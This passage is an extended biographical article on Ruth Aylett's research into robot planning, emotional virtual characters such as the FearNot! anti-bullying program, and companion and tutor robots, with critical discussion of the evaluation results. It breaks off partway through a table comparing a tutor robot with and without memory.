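# Ruth Aylett: Computer Scientist of Affective Agents and Social Robots

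## How did Ruth Aylett come to work on robots and artificial characters?

Ruth Aylett (born 1951) is a British computer scientist and Professor Emeritus at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. She builds robots and animated characters that model and express emotion. An affective agent is a program or robot with an internal model of emotion that influences what it does or shows. An intelligent virtual agent is an animated character that chooses its own actions in a computer-generated world. A social robot interacts with people through speech, expression, gesture or other social signals. The categories overlap, since a robot tutor whose emotional state alters its tone of voice is both a social robot and an affective agent. In Heriot-Watt University's career profile *Ruth Aylett*, she describes social robotics as the problem of embedding robots successfully in "normal human social environments".

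### From economics to robot planning

Aylett took her first degree in mathematical economics at the London School of Economics and entered computing in 1976, when she joined ICL, then a large British computer manufacturer, as a graduate trainee. She spent three years in technical support, then moved to the micro-computing laboratory at Sheffield University, where she became interested in artificial intelligence. She pursued that interest for five years as a lecturer at the polytechnic that is now Sheffield Hallam University, working on natural language, intelligent interfaces and cognitive modelling (programs that imitate human thinking). In 1989 she took a post at Edinburgh University's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, where she specialised in knowledge engineering, which means putting what an expert knows into a form that a program can use.

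These dates come from her own biography, Heriot-Watt University's *Ruth Aylett BSc, MBCS, CEng*. Its footer gives 22 October 2004 as the last update, but the text mentions a talk at a 2016 conference, so the footer date is unreliable. Conference records from 1998 and 2005 also place her at Salford and then at Heriot-Watt. The dates before 1991 rest on her own account.

For the next two years Aylett headed the AI group of the National Advanced Robotics Research Centre, which had its premises at the University of Salford. Task planning was her particular responsibility. An AI planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. The programmer specifies the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes, and the planner looks for a sequence in which each action's conditions are met before it begins. The earliest paper in her entry in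 dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, dates from 1991. She wrote it with Alan Fish and Simon Bartrum, and it presents HELP, a "Hierarchical Execution-Led Planner for Robotic Domains". Execution occupied her for much of the decade, since a logically sound plan can still fail when a machine tries to carry it out.

### A planner for robots that react

In 1992 Aylett moved to Salford's IT Institute and began working on cooperating robots with the roboticist Dave Barnes. In *Research*, a Heriot-Watt University page about her work, she recalls that Rodney Brooks, Pattie Maes, Lucy Suchman and others had objected to classical planning in the 1980s. Classical planners assumed that they had an accurate model of the world and that nothing else would change it, which was seldom true in real settings. Brooks and others instead built behavioural architectures, in which sensors drive motors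 almost directly and the robot keeps little or no internal record of its surroundings.

Such robots respond quickly, but Aylett lists several objections to relying on reaction alone. Behaviours can conflict, the robot is inflexible, and it can settle into a local minimum, a position from which every small move looks worse even though there is a better one further away. For example, a robot drawn straight towards its target may get stuck in a dead end, because getting out would mean first moving away from the target.

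The Salford project, MACTA, combined the two approaches. Each robot had a stock of behaviour patterns, simple links between a sensor reading and a response. Several patterns were active at once, and the robot's movement at any moment combined their responses. A separate computer ran the planner, an existing program called UCPOP. The planner selected which group of patterns should be active for the robots' current goals, but did not directly control their movements.

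Suppose two robots have to carry a beam across a room. The planner divides the task into reaching the beam, lifting it, crossing the room and putting it down. For the first stage, it switches on patterns for approaching an object and avoiding obstacles. For the crossing, it switches on a different group, perhaps one that keeps each robot at a fixed distance from its partner. If someone leaves a chair in the way, the robots go round it without a new plan, because obstacle avoidance is in the active group.

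The division of labour was less tidy than this suggests. Aylett, Barnes, Alexandra Coddington and Robert Ghanea-Hercock addressed the problem in a 1997 paper listed in dblp as *What Does a Planner Need to Know About Execution?* A planner deals in separate actions with definite results, whereas a behavioural robot produces continuous movement out of several responses at once. This makes it hard to write a planner without regard to the machines that carry out its plans, which would be the ideal. Somebody has to specify what a given group of patterns will achieve in a given setting, and how the robot can detect that it has finished. The team proposed some solutions and concluded that a clean interface between a planner and its execution systems is very difficult to produce.

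MACTA's planner could change the robots' behaviour, but Aylett came to think that the lower level also needed a way to influence the planner. If two robots jam in a doorway, their behaviour patterns can go on firing indefinitely, so something has to prompt a new plan. On her Heriot-Watt University research page, she suggests that emotions such as frustration, fear and anger might provide this connection, since one role of emotion in animals seems to be to help regulate behaviour. In such a robot, frustration would be a signal that builds up while an action keeps failing and then triggers replanning. She thought emotion might also help at the higher level, in managing goals or deciding which of a very large number of possible plans to examine first.

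This hypothesis about control explains a good deal about her later career. She wanted emotion to play a part in how robots and animated characters worked, rather than being added to make them more likeable. Psychology offered her more than one way to model it. Appraisal theories hold that emotions result from judging events against one's goals and standards, which is comparatively easy to program. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, stressed the body's part in emotion and the dependence of thought on feeling. In Heriot-Watt University's *Agents and affective systems*, Aylett considers the tension between appraisal theory and the neurophysiological view unresolved.

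Meanwhile, she kept working on conventional planning. With Paul Chung and others, she used AI planners to work out operating procedures for chemical plants, and published on the subject from 1997 to 2001.

### Virtual Teletubbies

In 1998 Aylett joined Salford's new Centre for Virtual Environments as a senior lecturer, and in 2000 she became Professor of Intelligent Virtual Environments there. Her move into graphics began with Virtual Teletubbies, a project that reused robot software and put the characters of the British children's television programme into a three-dimensional world that a user could explore. She presented it at a conference in 1999.

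In *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* (2000), Aylett describes Teletubby characters that ran on Barnes's behavioural robot architecture, with virtual sensors in place of physical ones. Boxes drawn around objects registered contact, and a sensor that swept the space ahead let a Teletubby avoid obstacles. She first implemented the behaviours a robot would need to move about on sloping ground. A simple version of gravity kept both the Teletubbies and the user from flying.

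In MACTA, the planner switched between groups of behaviour patterns. The Teletubbies used internal drives instead of a planner. Their hunger, fatigue and curiosity rose and fell, and the levels of these drives activated one group or another. A hungry Teletubby headed for the dome to get food, and a curious one went to investigate an unfamiliar object.

The transfer made perception much easier than it is for a robot. When an object lay in a Teletubby's line of sight, the software gave the character a symbolic description of it, without simulating a retina. A physical robot has to work out from raw sensor data that the thing in front of it is a chair. Aylett calls animated characters a testbed for questions that robotics also investigates, such as how an agent selects its next action and how it deals with others. They are a fair test for those questions, but a character that receives labelled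 objects cannot test whether the same design would work with poor perception.

The project also gave her the new problem of how to produce a story. Television narrative follows a tight script, which a user can disrupt by wandering off or looking elsewhere. Aylett drew her answer from behavioural robotics, where complex behaviour emerges from interactions between simple components. She thought a story might emerge in the same way from characters pursuing their own ends, and she called this emergent narrative. Her example is a television episode in which a small pink cloud drifts into the Teletubbies' world. The Noo-noo, a vacuum cleaner on wheels, sucks it up, begins to tidy away things that are not rubbish, and recovers only when it expels the cloud. She argued that if the Noo-noo had a rich enough set of behaviours, the cloud's arrival could set off that sequence without a script.

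She acknowledged that the story may fail to emerge, or may emerge where the user is not looking. "There are a lot of very boring football matches too," she wrote. She also thought hunger, fatigue and curiosity were not enough to produce interesting encounters, and wanted to build a wider range of emotions into the architecture in a more principled way.

### Intelligent virtual environments and the conference

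Aylett's chair at Salford was in intelligent virtual environments, a field she was helping to define. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Virtual Reality* (2000), she and Michael Luck, who worked on software agents, surveyed ways of combining artificial intelligence and artificial life with virtual environments. They used the term "intelligent virtual environments" for several quite different kinds of system. In some, the environment supplies knowledge to guide or assist the user. In others, the user appears as an avatar that acts partly on its own, or shares the world with characters that act independently. They warned that the two research communities would duplicate each other's work unless they learned from each other.

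Aylett illustrates the need for knowledge with a virtual model of an RAF Tornado, a military jet. Users can fly around it and admire it, but they will learn little unless the system also holds information about the parts, how they relate and what they do. In the ELVIS project, she and her colleagues put a symbolic model of the world at the centre of such systems and treated the graphics as a display of what happens in that model. The same knowledge and behaviour could then drive a flat picture, a 3D scene or augmented reality. The usual practice was to write the intelligence straight into a graphics system, often a commercial game engine, which made it hard to reuse elsewhere.

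By the following year, characters were more prominent. In *Intelligent Virtual Environments*, Aylett and Cavazza (2001) treated intelligent virtual agents as a major application area and reviewed how they move, sense, behave and show emotion. Aylett disagreed here with graphics researchers who pursued photographic realism. She held that a character can be believable without looking natural, and that a very lifelike one raises expectations that a small flaw will disappoint.

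Aylett was involved in the International Conference on Intelligent Virtual Agents (IVA) from the start. The workshop list for the 1998 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI-98) gives her, with a Salford address, as the contact for a workshop on "Intelligent virtual environments". Panayiotopoulos, Gratch and colleagues (2005), in *Intelligent Virtual Agents*, trace the IVA conference to that workshop, which took place in Brighton. A second workshop followed in Salford in 1999, and later meetings took place in Madrid in 2001 and at Irsee in Germany in 2003. The IVA website lists Salford as the location in both 1998 and 1999, but the 2005 account is more specific, and Aylett was one of its signatories.

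The 2005 meeting, on the Greek island of Kos, drew 69 submissions, and Aylett was one of its five conference chairs. The conference has been annual for most of the time since. St Andrews HCI Research Group's *Ruth Aylett, Team-buddy* (2013), the announcement of a talk she gave that year, describes her as "a founder" of the conference. She seems not to have been the only one, since Daniel Ballin, for example, edited the 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2006 proceedings with her. She also co-edited the proceedings for Edinburgh in 2013 and Glasgow in 2024.

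### Heriot-Watt and her present position

Aylett moved to Heriot-Watt in 2004. Between 2001 and 2012 she led three European projects, the first of which began while she was still at Salford. VICTEC and eCIRCUS produced characters for anti-bullying education, and eCUTE dealt with sensitivity to other cultures. She also led RIDERS, a British research network on interactive narrative. In Heriot-Watt University's *Selected Publications* she describes a gap after the robot and chemical-plant work in which she dealt only with graphical characters, although her publication list includes a 2006 feasibility study of planning on board spacecraft. The gap ended in 2008 with LIREC, a project on long-lived robot companions. EMOTE, on a robot tutor, followed from 2012, and later SoCoRo, on robots that might help autistic adults practise reading social signals.

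Aylett seems to have become Professor Emeritus in Computer Science at Heriot-Watt by April 2026, when Holyrood's *Ruth Aylett*, a speaker page on the Scottish political magazine's events site, listed her under that title. In July 2026, The New Real's *Ruth Aylett*, a profile on the site of an arts and AI group, still listed her as "Professor". The profile is probably more out of date despite its later date, because it presents the robot project for autistic adults as her current work, while the project's papers in dblp end in 2021. Neither page says when her title changed.

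In 2024 she edited the Glasgow proceedings with Rachael Jack and four others. That year she also co-wrote two papers on characters for people with dementia, one of them a demonstration of a system called AMPER, and a paper with Mio Firkins on whether computer games could have a Bechdel test (the test of whether two women in a film talk about something other than a man). dblp, last updated in May 2025, lists no later work by her. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics still listed her in June 2026, without a title. Her interests listed there include human-robot interaction, affective architectures and action selection.

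## How do her emotional characters work, and did they help bullied children?

Aylett's Virtual Teletubbies had run into a problem she later called the narrative paradox. An author's plot requires particular actions at the right place and time, which conflicts with the user's freedom to roam. Restricting the user protects the plot but removes much of what makes a virtual world worth exploring.

Her answer is emergent narrative, which has no fixed plot. She developed it with Sandy Louchart, who worked at Salford and then at Heriot-Watt. In *From Synthetic Characters to Virtual Actors*, Louchart and Aylett (2007) reason that if the characters choose their own actions, the user can too, on the same terms. The author still invents the characters, gives them goals and decides where they meet, but no longer controls the order of events or the ending.

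In *Narrative*, a page about her research, Aylett says film was a poor model for this because hardly any other medium gives its makers such tight control. She and Louchart looked instead at interactive theatre and role-playing games, in which a gamesmaster adjusts events during play. Aylett had already conceded that a good story may not emerge, but she and Louchart argue that the participant's experience matters more than the drama a spectator would see.

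### A play about bullying, without a script

School bullying was a manageable subject for trying the idea, since real bullying comes in short, repetitive episodes that need little plot. The VICTEC project, which had five partners in Britain, Germany and Portugal, took up the subject. *FearNot!* (Aylett, Louchart and colleagues, 2005) describes the project's program, which shows animated children in a virtual school. Theatre companies already performed plays about bullying for school classes, but a bullied child in the audience may be sitting near the bully and feel unable to speak. Software could let each child take part alone.

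The child watches an episode in which one character bullies another. The victim asks for help, and the child types in advice as an "invisible friend". The next episode shows what the victim does with it. The structure comes from Forum Theatre, a method of the Brazilian dramatist Augusto Boal, in which groups in the audience advise an actor who stays in role between scenes. Children cannot step into the episodes themselves, which gives bullied children some distance and prevents the program from becoming a game of "bash the bully", in which a child could hurt the characters at no risk.

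The team first tried a script, but in the version that children tested in June 2004, only the last of three episodes depended on the child's advice. Children complained that the victim ignored them. Writing more branches was not practical because a child could give about seven kinds of advice on each of two occasions, creating up to 49 routes through the story. The team therefore let the characters generate the episodes. A program called the Stage Manager still chose the place and characters for each episode and decided when to end it. If the child advised the victim to tell a teacher, that conversation took place offstage, so the team did not have to portray a teacher who might handle it badly.

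### From an event to an emotion to an action

João Dias and Ana Paiva, computer scientists in Portugal, built the characters' architecture, FAtiMA ("FearNot! Affective Mind Architecture"), with Aylett's team. Every character runs its own copy and goes through the same steps.

When something happens in the virtual school, the character first appraises it. The rules come from a 1988 theory of emotion by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, which sorts emotions into 22 types. A rule scores an event on how desirable it is for the character, how desirable it is for someone else and how praiseworthy the act was. These scores determine which emotion arises and how strong it is. Each character also has its own threshold and rate of decay for every emotion, so a timid character can become frightened more easily and stay frightened longer.

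Emotion then leads to action in two ways. A strong emotion can set off an immediate reaction, such as crying, that serves no goal. It can also lead to coping, a term from the psychologist Richard Lazarus. The character either plans actions to change its situation (problem-focused coping) or changes its own view of the situation, for example by lowering the importance of a goal it cannot reach (emotion-focused coping). The planner works on whichever intention has the most intense emotion attached to it. Aylett had earlier suggested that emotion could help a robot manage its goals, and here it helps an animated child manage them.

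The software handles hope and fear separately because they concern events that have not happened yet. It derives them from the character's plans, using the importance of the goal and the chance of success.

An episode in the 2005 paper shows these parts working together. John, the victim, is studying in a classroom when Luke comes in. Luke dislikes John and reacts by immediately insulting him. The insult activates John's goal of fighting back, and his planner looks for a way to do it. Every option carries some risk that Luke will hit him, which threatens his goal of not getting hurt.

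This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the real calculation to multiplication. Suppose fighting back has an importance of 4 and a 50% chance of success, so John's hope is 2. Avoiding injury has an importance of 6, and the chance of injury is 60%, so his fear is 3.6. His fear is stronger than his hope, so he drops the plan and does nothing.

Luke, meanwhile, notices John's book on the table and plans to push it to the floor. He expects to succeed, and the software shows his hope as a happy face. One of the paper's sample rules gives pushing a book a desirability of 5. Once the book is on the floor, Luke gloats and taunts John. When John goes to pick it up, Luke pushes him from behind. John may or may not fall, depending on a probability set in the graphics software. If he falls, he cries. Another sample rule, which fits Luke, gives crying a desirability of 9 for the character who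 sees it and −10 for the other character, and a praiseworthiness of −5. Luke therefore enjoys John's distress and blames him for crying, and he threatens John to make him stop.

John next appears in the library and asks the child for help. If the child types that he should hit back, the program raises the importance of fighting back rather than making him obey. In the invented example, an increase from 4 to 8 would lift hope to 4, just above fear, and John would stand up to Luke at their next meeting. If he fights back and gets hurt, his fear increases, and he will refuse the same advice next time.

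Aylett and her colleagues tried this version with eleven children at a Portuguese school. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the average score for whether the victim followed the children's advice was 1.7, compared with 2.3 for the scripted version. For whether the children had helped him, the averages were 1.27 and 1.8. Better presentation is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the characters in the new version had no voices and some children could not read the lines before they disappeared. However, eleven children is a very small sample, and the scores for the scripted version came from a different and much larger group.

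The approach took a lot of work to build. Nobody could test a story until the whole architecture worked, and autonomous characters walked through the furniture. Sometimes the Stage Manager brought a bully and a victim together and no bullying took place, which also happens in real schools but is a problem in a lesson about bullying.

### Choosing an action for its effect on others

FAtiMA characters normally choose the action connected with their own strongest emotion. An actor also considers how an action will affect everyone else in the scene. Louchart and Aylett gave characters this ability through double appraisal, in which a character weighs the emotional effect of an action before choosing it.

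The character first appraises the situation as usual and shortlists the actions its emotions favour most. It then imagines each one happening to itself. A character thinking of hitting someone runs "someone hits me" through its own appraisal rules, using a copy of its emotional state so that imagining the blow does not upset it. The strongest emotion this produces counts as the action's impact, and the character carries out the action with the greatest impact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Luke's own emotions favour an insult (7) over a push (6), but that he would react more strongly to being pushed (8) than to being insulted (4). Luke would choose the insult under ordinary FAtiMA and the push under double appraisal.

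The method does not make characters kinder, because the cruellest action may have the greatest impact. It also assumes that everyone would feel as the character does. In *If I were you*, Aylett and Louchart (2008) therefore tested a variant that used copies of the other characters' actual emotional systems, which no human actor could do.

For the test they wrote a new scenario about five people exploring an Egyptian pyramid that contains an alien spaceship. The software generated five versions of one short scene, and 46 people judged them as text. The story from the original architecture came last in both the ranking and the marks for dramatic interest. The difference was clear in the ranking, which 15 people completed, but weaker in the marks from all 46 (p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Characters that read the others' minds brought no clear improvement over characters that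 assumed the others felt as they did. The gain seems to come from considering emotional impact at all, though one scene is limited evidence for that.

### The trial in 27 schools

Double appraisal was meant to improve the drama, but the more important question for FearNot! was whether it reduced bullying. eCIRCUS, the successor to VICTEC, funded a large trial in the 2007–08 school year. *Virtual learning intervention to reduce bullying victimization in primary school* (Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues, 2010) reports the results, and Aylett is the last of its twelve authors. The trial enrolled 1,129 children (average age 8.9) in 18 British and 9 German primary schools.

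The researchers had planned to allocate classes at random, but many schools had computers that could not run the software reliably. They gave FearNot! to the classes with up-to-date machines and made the rest a control group, which would get it after the study. Children in the FearNot! classes used the software alone in three weekly sessions of about 30 minutes. All the children answered questionnaires beforehand, and again one week and four weeks after the sessions ended. Children counted as victims if they reported being bullied more than four times in the past month, either directly (hitting, threats, name-calling) or relationally (exclusion, rumours). The table shows how many of the original victims no longer counted as victims at each follow-up.

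| Follow-up | FearNot! classes | Control classes | Adjusted relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, both countries | 53 of 106 (50.0%) | 44 of 124 (35.5%) | 1.41 (1.02–1.81) |
| One week, UK | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 21 of 77 (27.3%) | 1.90 (1.23–2.57) |
| One week, Germany | 22 of 47 (46.8%) | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 0.96 (0.58–1.37) |
| Four weeks, both countries | 56 of 104 (53.8%) | 62 of 123 (50.4%) | 1.06 (0.76–1.36) |
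| Four weeks, UK | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | 33 of 76 (43.4%) | 1.10 (0.66–1.56) |
| Four weeks, Germany | 28 of 47 (59.6%) | 29 of 47 (61.7%) | 1.02 (0.63–1.33) |

After one week, victims who had used FearNot! were about 1.4 times as likely to have escaped bullying as victims in the control group, or roughly one extra escape for every seven victims. The confidence interval for this ratio only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect. After four weeks the advantage had gone, mainly because the control group had caught up. FearNot! may have sped up an escape that many of these children would have made anyway.

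Among all the children, victims or not, the risk of victimisation after one week was 26% lower in the FearNot! classes, but the difference was not statistically significant (0.74, 0.52–1.02). In Britain alone, the reduction was 40% and significant. Neither result lasted to four weeks. The researchers also checked for a possible harm, that FearNot! might lead more children to bully others, and found that it did not.

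Sapouna and colleagues also tested whether children who used the software more benefited more (a dose-response relationship). For each additional conversation with the virtual victim, a bullied child's odds of escaping rose by about 9% (odds ratio 1.09, 1.003–1.18). Watching more episodes or spending longer on the software made no difference. They took this as evidence that the benefit came from giving advice. The evidence is weak because children who wrote more advice may have differed in other ways, such as confidence or reading ability. The relationship also did not appear when the British victims were analysed separately, although they were the group FearNot! seemed to help.

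The researchers pointed out, to explain the difference between the countries, that the British children were about a year older and probably read and wrote better. British classes were also more used to computers, and their teachers liked the software more. Seven of the ten German teachers said they would probably or definitely not use it again, compared with two of the thirteen British teachers.

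The FearNot! groups did about equally well in the two countries, with 52.5% of victims escaping bullying in Britain and 46.8% in Germany. The control groups were much further apart, at 27.3% and 48.9%. Most of the difference between the countries therefore comes from German victims who escaped bullying without the program. The children's reading and the teachers' attitudes to the software do not account for that, because those explanations concern how well FearNot! worked.

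The most serious weakness of the design is the lack of random allocation. The two groups were similar in age, gender, class size and social background, but schools with better computers may differ in ways that nobody measured. The children also knew whether they had used FearNot! when they reported their own victimisation. The questions covered the previous month, so the first follow-up included the weeks of the sessions. The researchers had fewer than the 152 victims per group that they had calculated they needed, which makes the separate country results especially uncertain. Technical problems also cut the average time on the software from the intended 90 minutes to 52.

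In a later paper on the project, *FearNot!*, Vannini, Watson and colleagues (2011) found the opposite pattern for bystanders. They report that the program helped previously uninvolved children become defenders of victims in Germany, but not in Britain. The findings are compatible because they concern different children, but together they make it hard to say that FearNot! simply worked in one country and failed in the other.

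### Games about other cultures

The same collaborators then applied emotional characters to misunderstandings between cultures. ORIENT, the subject of a 2008 paper, was a role-playing game meant to encourage empathy across cultures. Traveller and MIXER followed in the eCUTE project. Players controlled Traveller with body gestures that users had helped to define. In MIXER, the subject of the 2014 paper *Werewolves, Cheats, and Cultural Sensitivity*, children communicated with the characters through pictures.

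Lynne Hall of the University of Sunderland worked on all these projects and paid particular attention to what children thought of the characters. She led a 2006 paper on designing FearNot!'s appearance around children's expectations and a 2013 paper on making the evaluation of an educational game part of the play. FearNot!'s trial results do not apply to the cultural games, because understanding an unfamiliar group is a different skill from coping with a bully.

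### Characters that run on language models

These systems are now part of the field's history, although some of the software is still in use. *GRETA* (2025) describes a platform for animated characters that can use a later version of FAtiMA to decide what a character intends, including whether it has enough rapport with the user to touch them. Most new work uses large language models, which can respond to almost anything a child writes. FearNot! matched typed advice to templates, which was one of its worst limitations.

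The closest comparison with a hand-built character also involves a bullied child. Lilobot is a simulated nine-year-old with whom volunteers can practise for work on a children's helpline. Its original version uses hand-written beliefs, desires and intentions rather than emotional appraisal like FAtiMA's. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, kept these and added a language model to interpret what the trainee wrote and to word the child's replies. The 37 participants tried both versions and found the one with the language model more believable, though the evidence that it was more engaging was weaker. Because both versions had an explicit model of the child's mind, the experiment shows the value of better language but not that a language model can do without such a model.

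Other studies suggest that an explicit model of emotion still helps. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes a language model that works through a structured appraisal before it replies, and removing that structure lowered its empathy scores. *Sentipolis* (2026) gives simulated people an emotional state that fades with time, much as FAtiMA's emotions do. Removing the fading made them less believable, and disconnecting emotion from memory made their behaviour less consistent from one meeting to the next. But the full system did worse on empathy and on following social rules, apparently because strong emotions overrode politeness. Another language model gave these scores, so they may not match people's judgments.

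Language models can also overdo emotion. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated medical patients with human actors playing the same kind of role. About 69% of the actors' replies were emotionally neutral. The language models' share was 18 percentage points lower, and they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. Some models overdid emotion much more than others. In FAtiMA, a designer could correct an overly fearful character by raising its threshold for fear.

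*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) returns to emergent narrative. It describes three ways of running an interactive *Little Red Riding Hood*, one of which leaves events to autonomous characters that act independently of the player. The researchers expected that version to produce the most emergent stories, as Aylett conjectured in 1999.

Anti-bullying programs have changed in a similar way. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' perspective on AI-based Multi-Agent Simulation Design to Combat School Bullying*, cite FearNot! as a predecessor and argue that earlier games often missed the group dynamics of bullying. In their system, language models play the bully, an accomplice and the victim, and the student is a bystander who can speak up during the incident, which FearNot! did not allow. *Attention* (2026) takes a similar approach with young adults on a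 simulated social network, and *Play-Testing REMind* (2026) has three robots act out the bullying. Lin and colleagues designed their prototype with teachers and asked them how useful and engaging it was. FearNot! faced a much harder test, because its trial asked children whether the bullying had stopped.

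## What happened when her companions and tutors met people?

LIREC ("Living with Robots and Interactive Companions"), a European project that ended in 2012, studied companions that have to remain welcome for months or years, whereas FearNot! had to hold a child's attention for three half-hour sessions. Aylett was one of LIREC's principal investigators. GAIPS's *LIREC*, a project page from Ana Paiva's research group in Lisbon, lists memory, emotion, communication and learning among the subjects that a theory of long-term companions had to cover. The partners also planned to test the theory in real social settings.

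### One companion in several bodies

A robot that can carry a telephone across an office cannot easily go home with its user. LIREC addressed this with migration, which moves an agent's identity and memory from one body to another, for example from a robot to a phone. In one version, the old body appears to fall asleep and the new one wakes up. The two may look nothing alike, so users need another reason to believe they are dealing with the same companion, and memory can provide one. Aylett and others found in 2013 that users saw an agent as more consistent in identity and more competent when it remembered events from its other bodies (cited in Hastie, Lim and colleagues, 2016, *I Remember You!*).

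A companion that remembers everything soon holds a lot of personal information, much of it useless. In 2009, Ho, Lim and colleagues proposed a memory that keeps events that matter to the companion or its user and forgets those that are ethically sensitive or have little long-term value (*An initial memory model for virtual and robot companions supporting migration*).

In *Forgetting Through Generalisation*, Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2011) describe a companion, built on a version of FAtiMA, that records each event as a list of attributes, such as who did what, when, and how desirable and praiseworthy it was. The Apriori algorithm, a standard data-mining method, then looks for combinations that recur. It keeps single values that appear in at least four events, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that meet the same threshold, and continues in this way up to combinations of six. In the team's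 example, the companion talks to a user called Amy about which fruit she likes. One combination appears five times, and from it the companion infers that talking to Amy is desirable. It can apply that conclusion later without going back through each conversation.

The team asked people whether they wanted a forgetful companion. In one study, 64 people read descriptions of robots and imagined living with one for six months. They preferred a memory that imitated human forgetting to a permanent one, with or without a reset button. In another, 20 people watched videos of a user talking to two versions of an animated companion, one with selective memory and one with total recall. They found the conversation with the selective version significantly more natural. Slightly more of them liked the version with total recall, but that difference was not significant. Lim and colleagues interpreted the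 two studies together as showing a trend in favour of selective memory. That interpretation is generous, since slightly more people liked total recall in the second study and nobody in either study had lived with a companion.

Forgetting also bears on privacy. Patricia Vargas, a roboticist at Heriot-Watt who later wrote a book with Aylett, worked with her on companion memory from 2009. In *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions*, Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues (2011) considered devices that automatically record data about their users and draw on it in later encounters. They argued for designing such a memory around the people it records, proposed a model, and assessed its ethical implications with a framework centred on action. Aylett was a co-author, and dblp shows that the paper appeared in a journal issue on "killer robots or friendly fridges" that she had edited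 with Greg Michaelson.

Migration makes the problem harder, because something a person tells a robot at home could come up later on a phone at work. Generalisation is only a partial remedy. The tasks the team had in mind included reminding people to take medicine. A companion that forgets every individual reminder but keeps the rule that Amy takes a certain drug each morning still holds the sensitive information.

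### Three weeks with a robot in the office

*Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI and Verbal Strategies* (Deshmukh, Lohan and colleagues, 2018) reports the project's final study, which put a "team buddy" called Sarah into a working office at Heriot-Watt. Sarah was a wheeled robot 1.2 metres tall, with a head that could look happy, sad or neutral. It greeted people, passed on messages, reminded them of appointments and brought them the telephone when it rang. It could speak but had no speech recognition, so people answered through a tablet. Five university employees aged 22 to 51 moved their desks into the robot's office for 15 working days.

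Sarah worked well technically. It ran autonomously throughout, apart from five navigation failures that the team fixed within minutes, and carried out 621 tasks. The battery was a problem because it lasted about three hours and took about as long to recharge. While people were present, Sarah spent 55% of the time on its charger, 41% waiting for a task and less than 4% carrying one out.

The researchers interviewed the five participants before the study, after a week and at the end, and asked them to keep diaries. Software classified their remarks as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 109 negative remarks, 25 concerned charging, with eight in the second week and 17 in the third. "It was just hours and hours of charging," one participant said. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that frustration grew over time. Frustration may have grown, but the last interview also invited participants to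 look back over all three weeks, which alone could have raised the count. Participants said the experience was fun but a little underwhelming. They had expected the robot to learn more about them.

The team had anticipated part of this problem. *Managing social constraints on recharge behaviour for robot companions using memory* (Deshmukh, Lim and colleagues, 2011) described a robot that learns when people arrive, leave and take breaks, so that it can recharge at a convenient time. In the office study, Sarah instead went to its charger when the battery ran low, and the 2018 paper recommends learned scheduling as one remedy.

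A follow-up experiment tested another possible remedy, better manners. Fifty people marked exam papers while the robot greeted them, delivered a message and told them about a phone call. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The robot first moved about normally and then did similar tasks from its charger. It apologised to half the participants for being stuck there and explained why, and it was more curt with the other half.

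Of the 50, 32 preferred the mobile robot, ten preferred the stationary one, and eight had no preference. But everyone met the mobile robot first, which may have influenced their choice. The apologies made no significant difference to ratings of the robot's usefulness, politeness or social presence, although people felt more strongly that they were in its company when it apologised. In videos of 30 participants, people stood closer to the apologetic robot during the greeting and the phone call, which the researchers took as a sign of comfort. But people may simply have come closer because the apologetic robot gave clearer instructions. It told them that it could not come to them and asked them to pick up the tablet it was carrying, whereas the curt robot only told them to use the tablet.

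### An empathic tutor, with and without a memory

Aylett was also a principal investigator on EMOTE, which set out to build an empathic robot tutor for pupils aged 11 to 13. The main subject was map reading. Children worked at a large touch table and followed instructions such as to find a museum 500 metres north of the railway station.

The robot tracked each skill from the children's answers and response times. A camera system classified a child's expression as positive, neutral or negative, and the software also treated a run of mistakes as a possible sign of distress. It combined valence (how pleasant the child's state seemed) with arousal (how agitated or calm the child was). The robot gave more help if a child seemed stressed and unhappy, tried to motivate a child who seemed bored, and helped less if the child was happy or absorbed.

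Obaid, Aylett and colleagues (2018), in *Endowing a Robotic Tutor with Empathic Qualities*, compared this robot with a version that lacked the empathic behaviour. The 26 children, aged 10 and 11, rated the empathic version as more empathic, but the researchers found no other significant difference in the children's relationship with the robot or in what they learned. A sample that small would miss most educational effects. If half the children met each version, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which would be very large for a short lesson.

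Sarah's type of head, EMYS, can make facial expressions. NAO, a small humanoid robot, cannot, but it can gesture. In *How Expressiveness of a Robotic Tutor is Perceived by Children*, Deshmukh, Janarthanam and colleagues reported preliminary results from 2016 in which children found NAO a friendlier, more pleasant and more empathic tutor than EMYS. The robots differ in much more than their faces, so the comparison cannot show that facial expressions did harm, but it does not support the assumption that an expressive face makes a robot seem more caring.

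Hastie and colleagues added memory and migration to EMOTE. They recruited 36 pupils aged 11 and 12, who worked in pairs because that was the school's practice. Each pair spent five minutes at the touch table with an EMYS robot called Susie. Susie then "teleported" to a tablet, which the children took outside for a treasure hunt along a set route. For half the pairs, the tablet Susie referred to the earlier session, for example by reminding them that they had already used the compass, while for the rest it gave the same advice without referring to that session. Neither version responded to the children's emotions outdoors, because the tablet lacked the sensors.

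| Measure | With memory | Without memory | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route score (out of 11) | 9.89 | 9.22 | Yes |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.2% | 83.3% | No |
| Time taken (minutes) | 37.3 | 34.8 | No |
| "I liked Susie" (out of 5) | 3.83 | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Soft-hearted", after the hunt (out of 5) | 3.83 | 4.33 | No |

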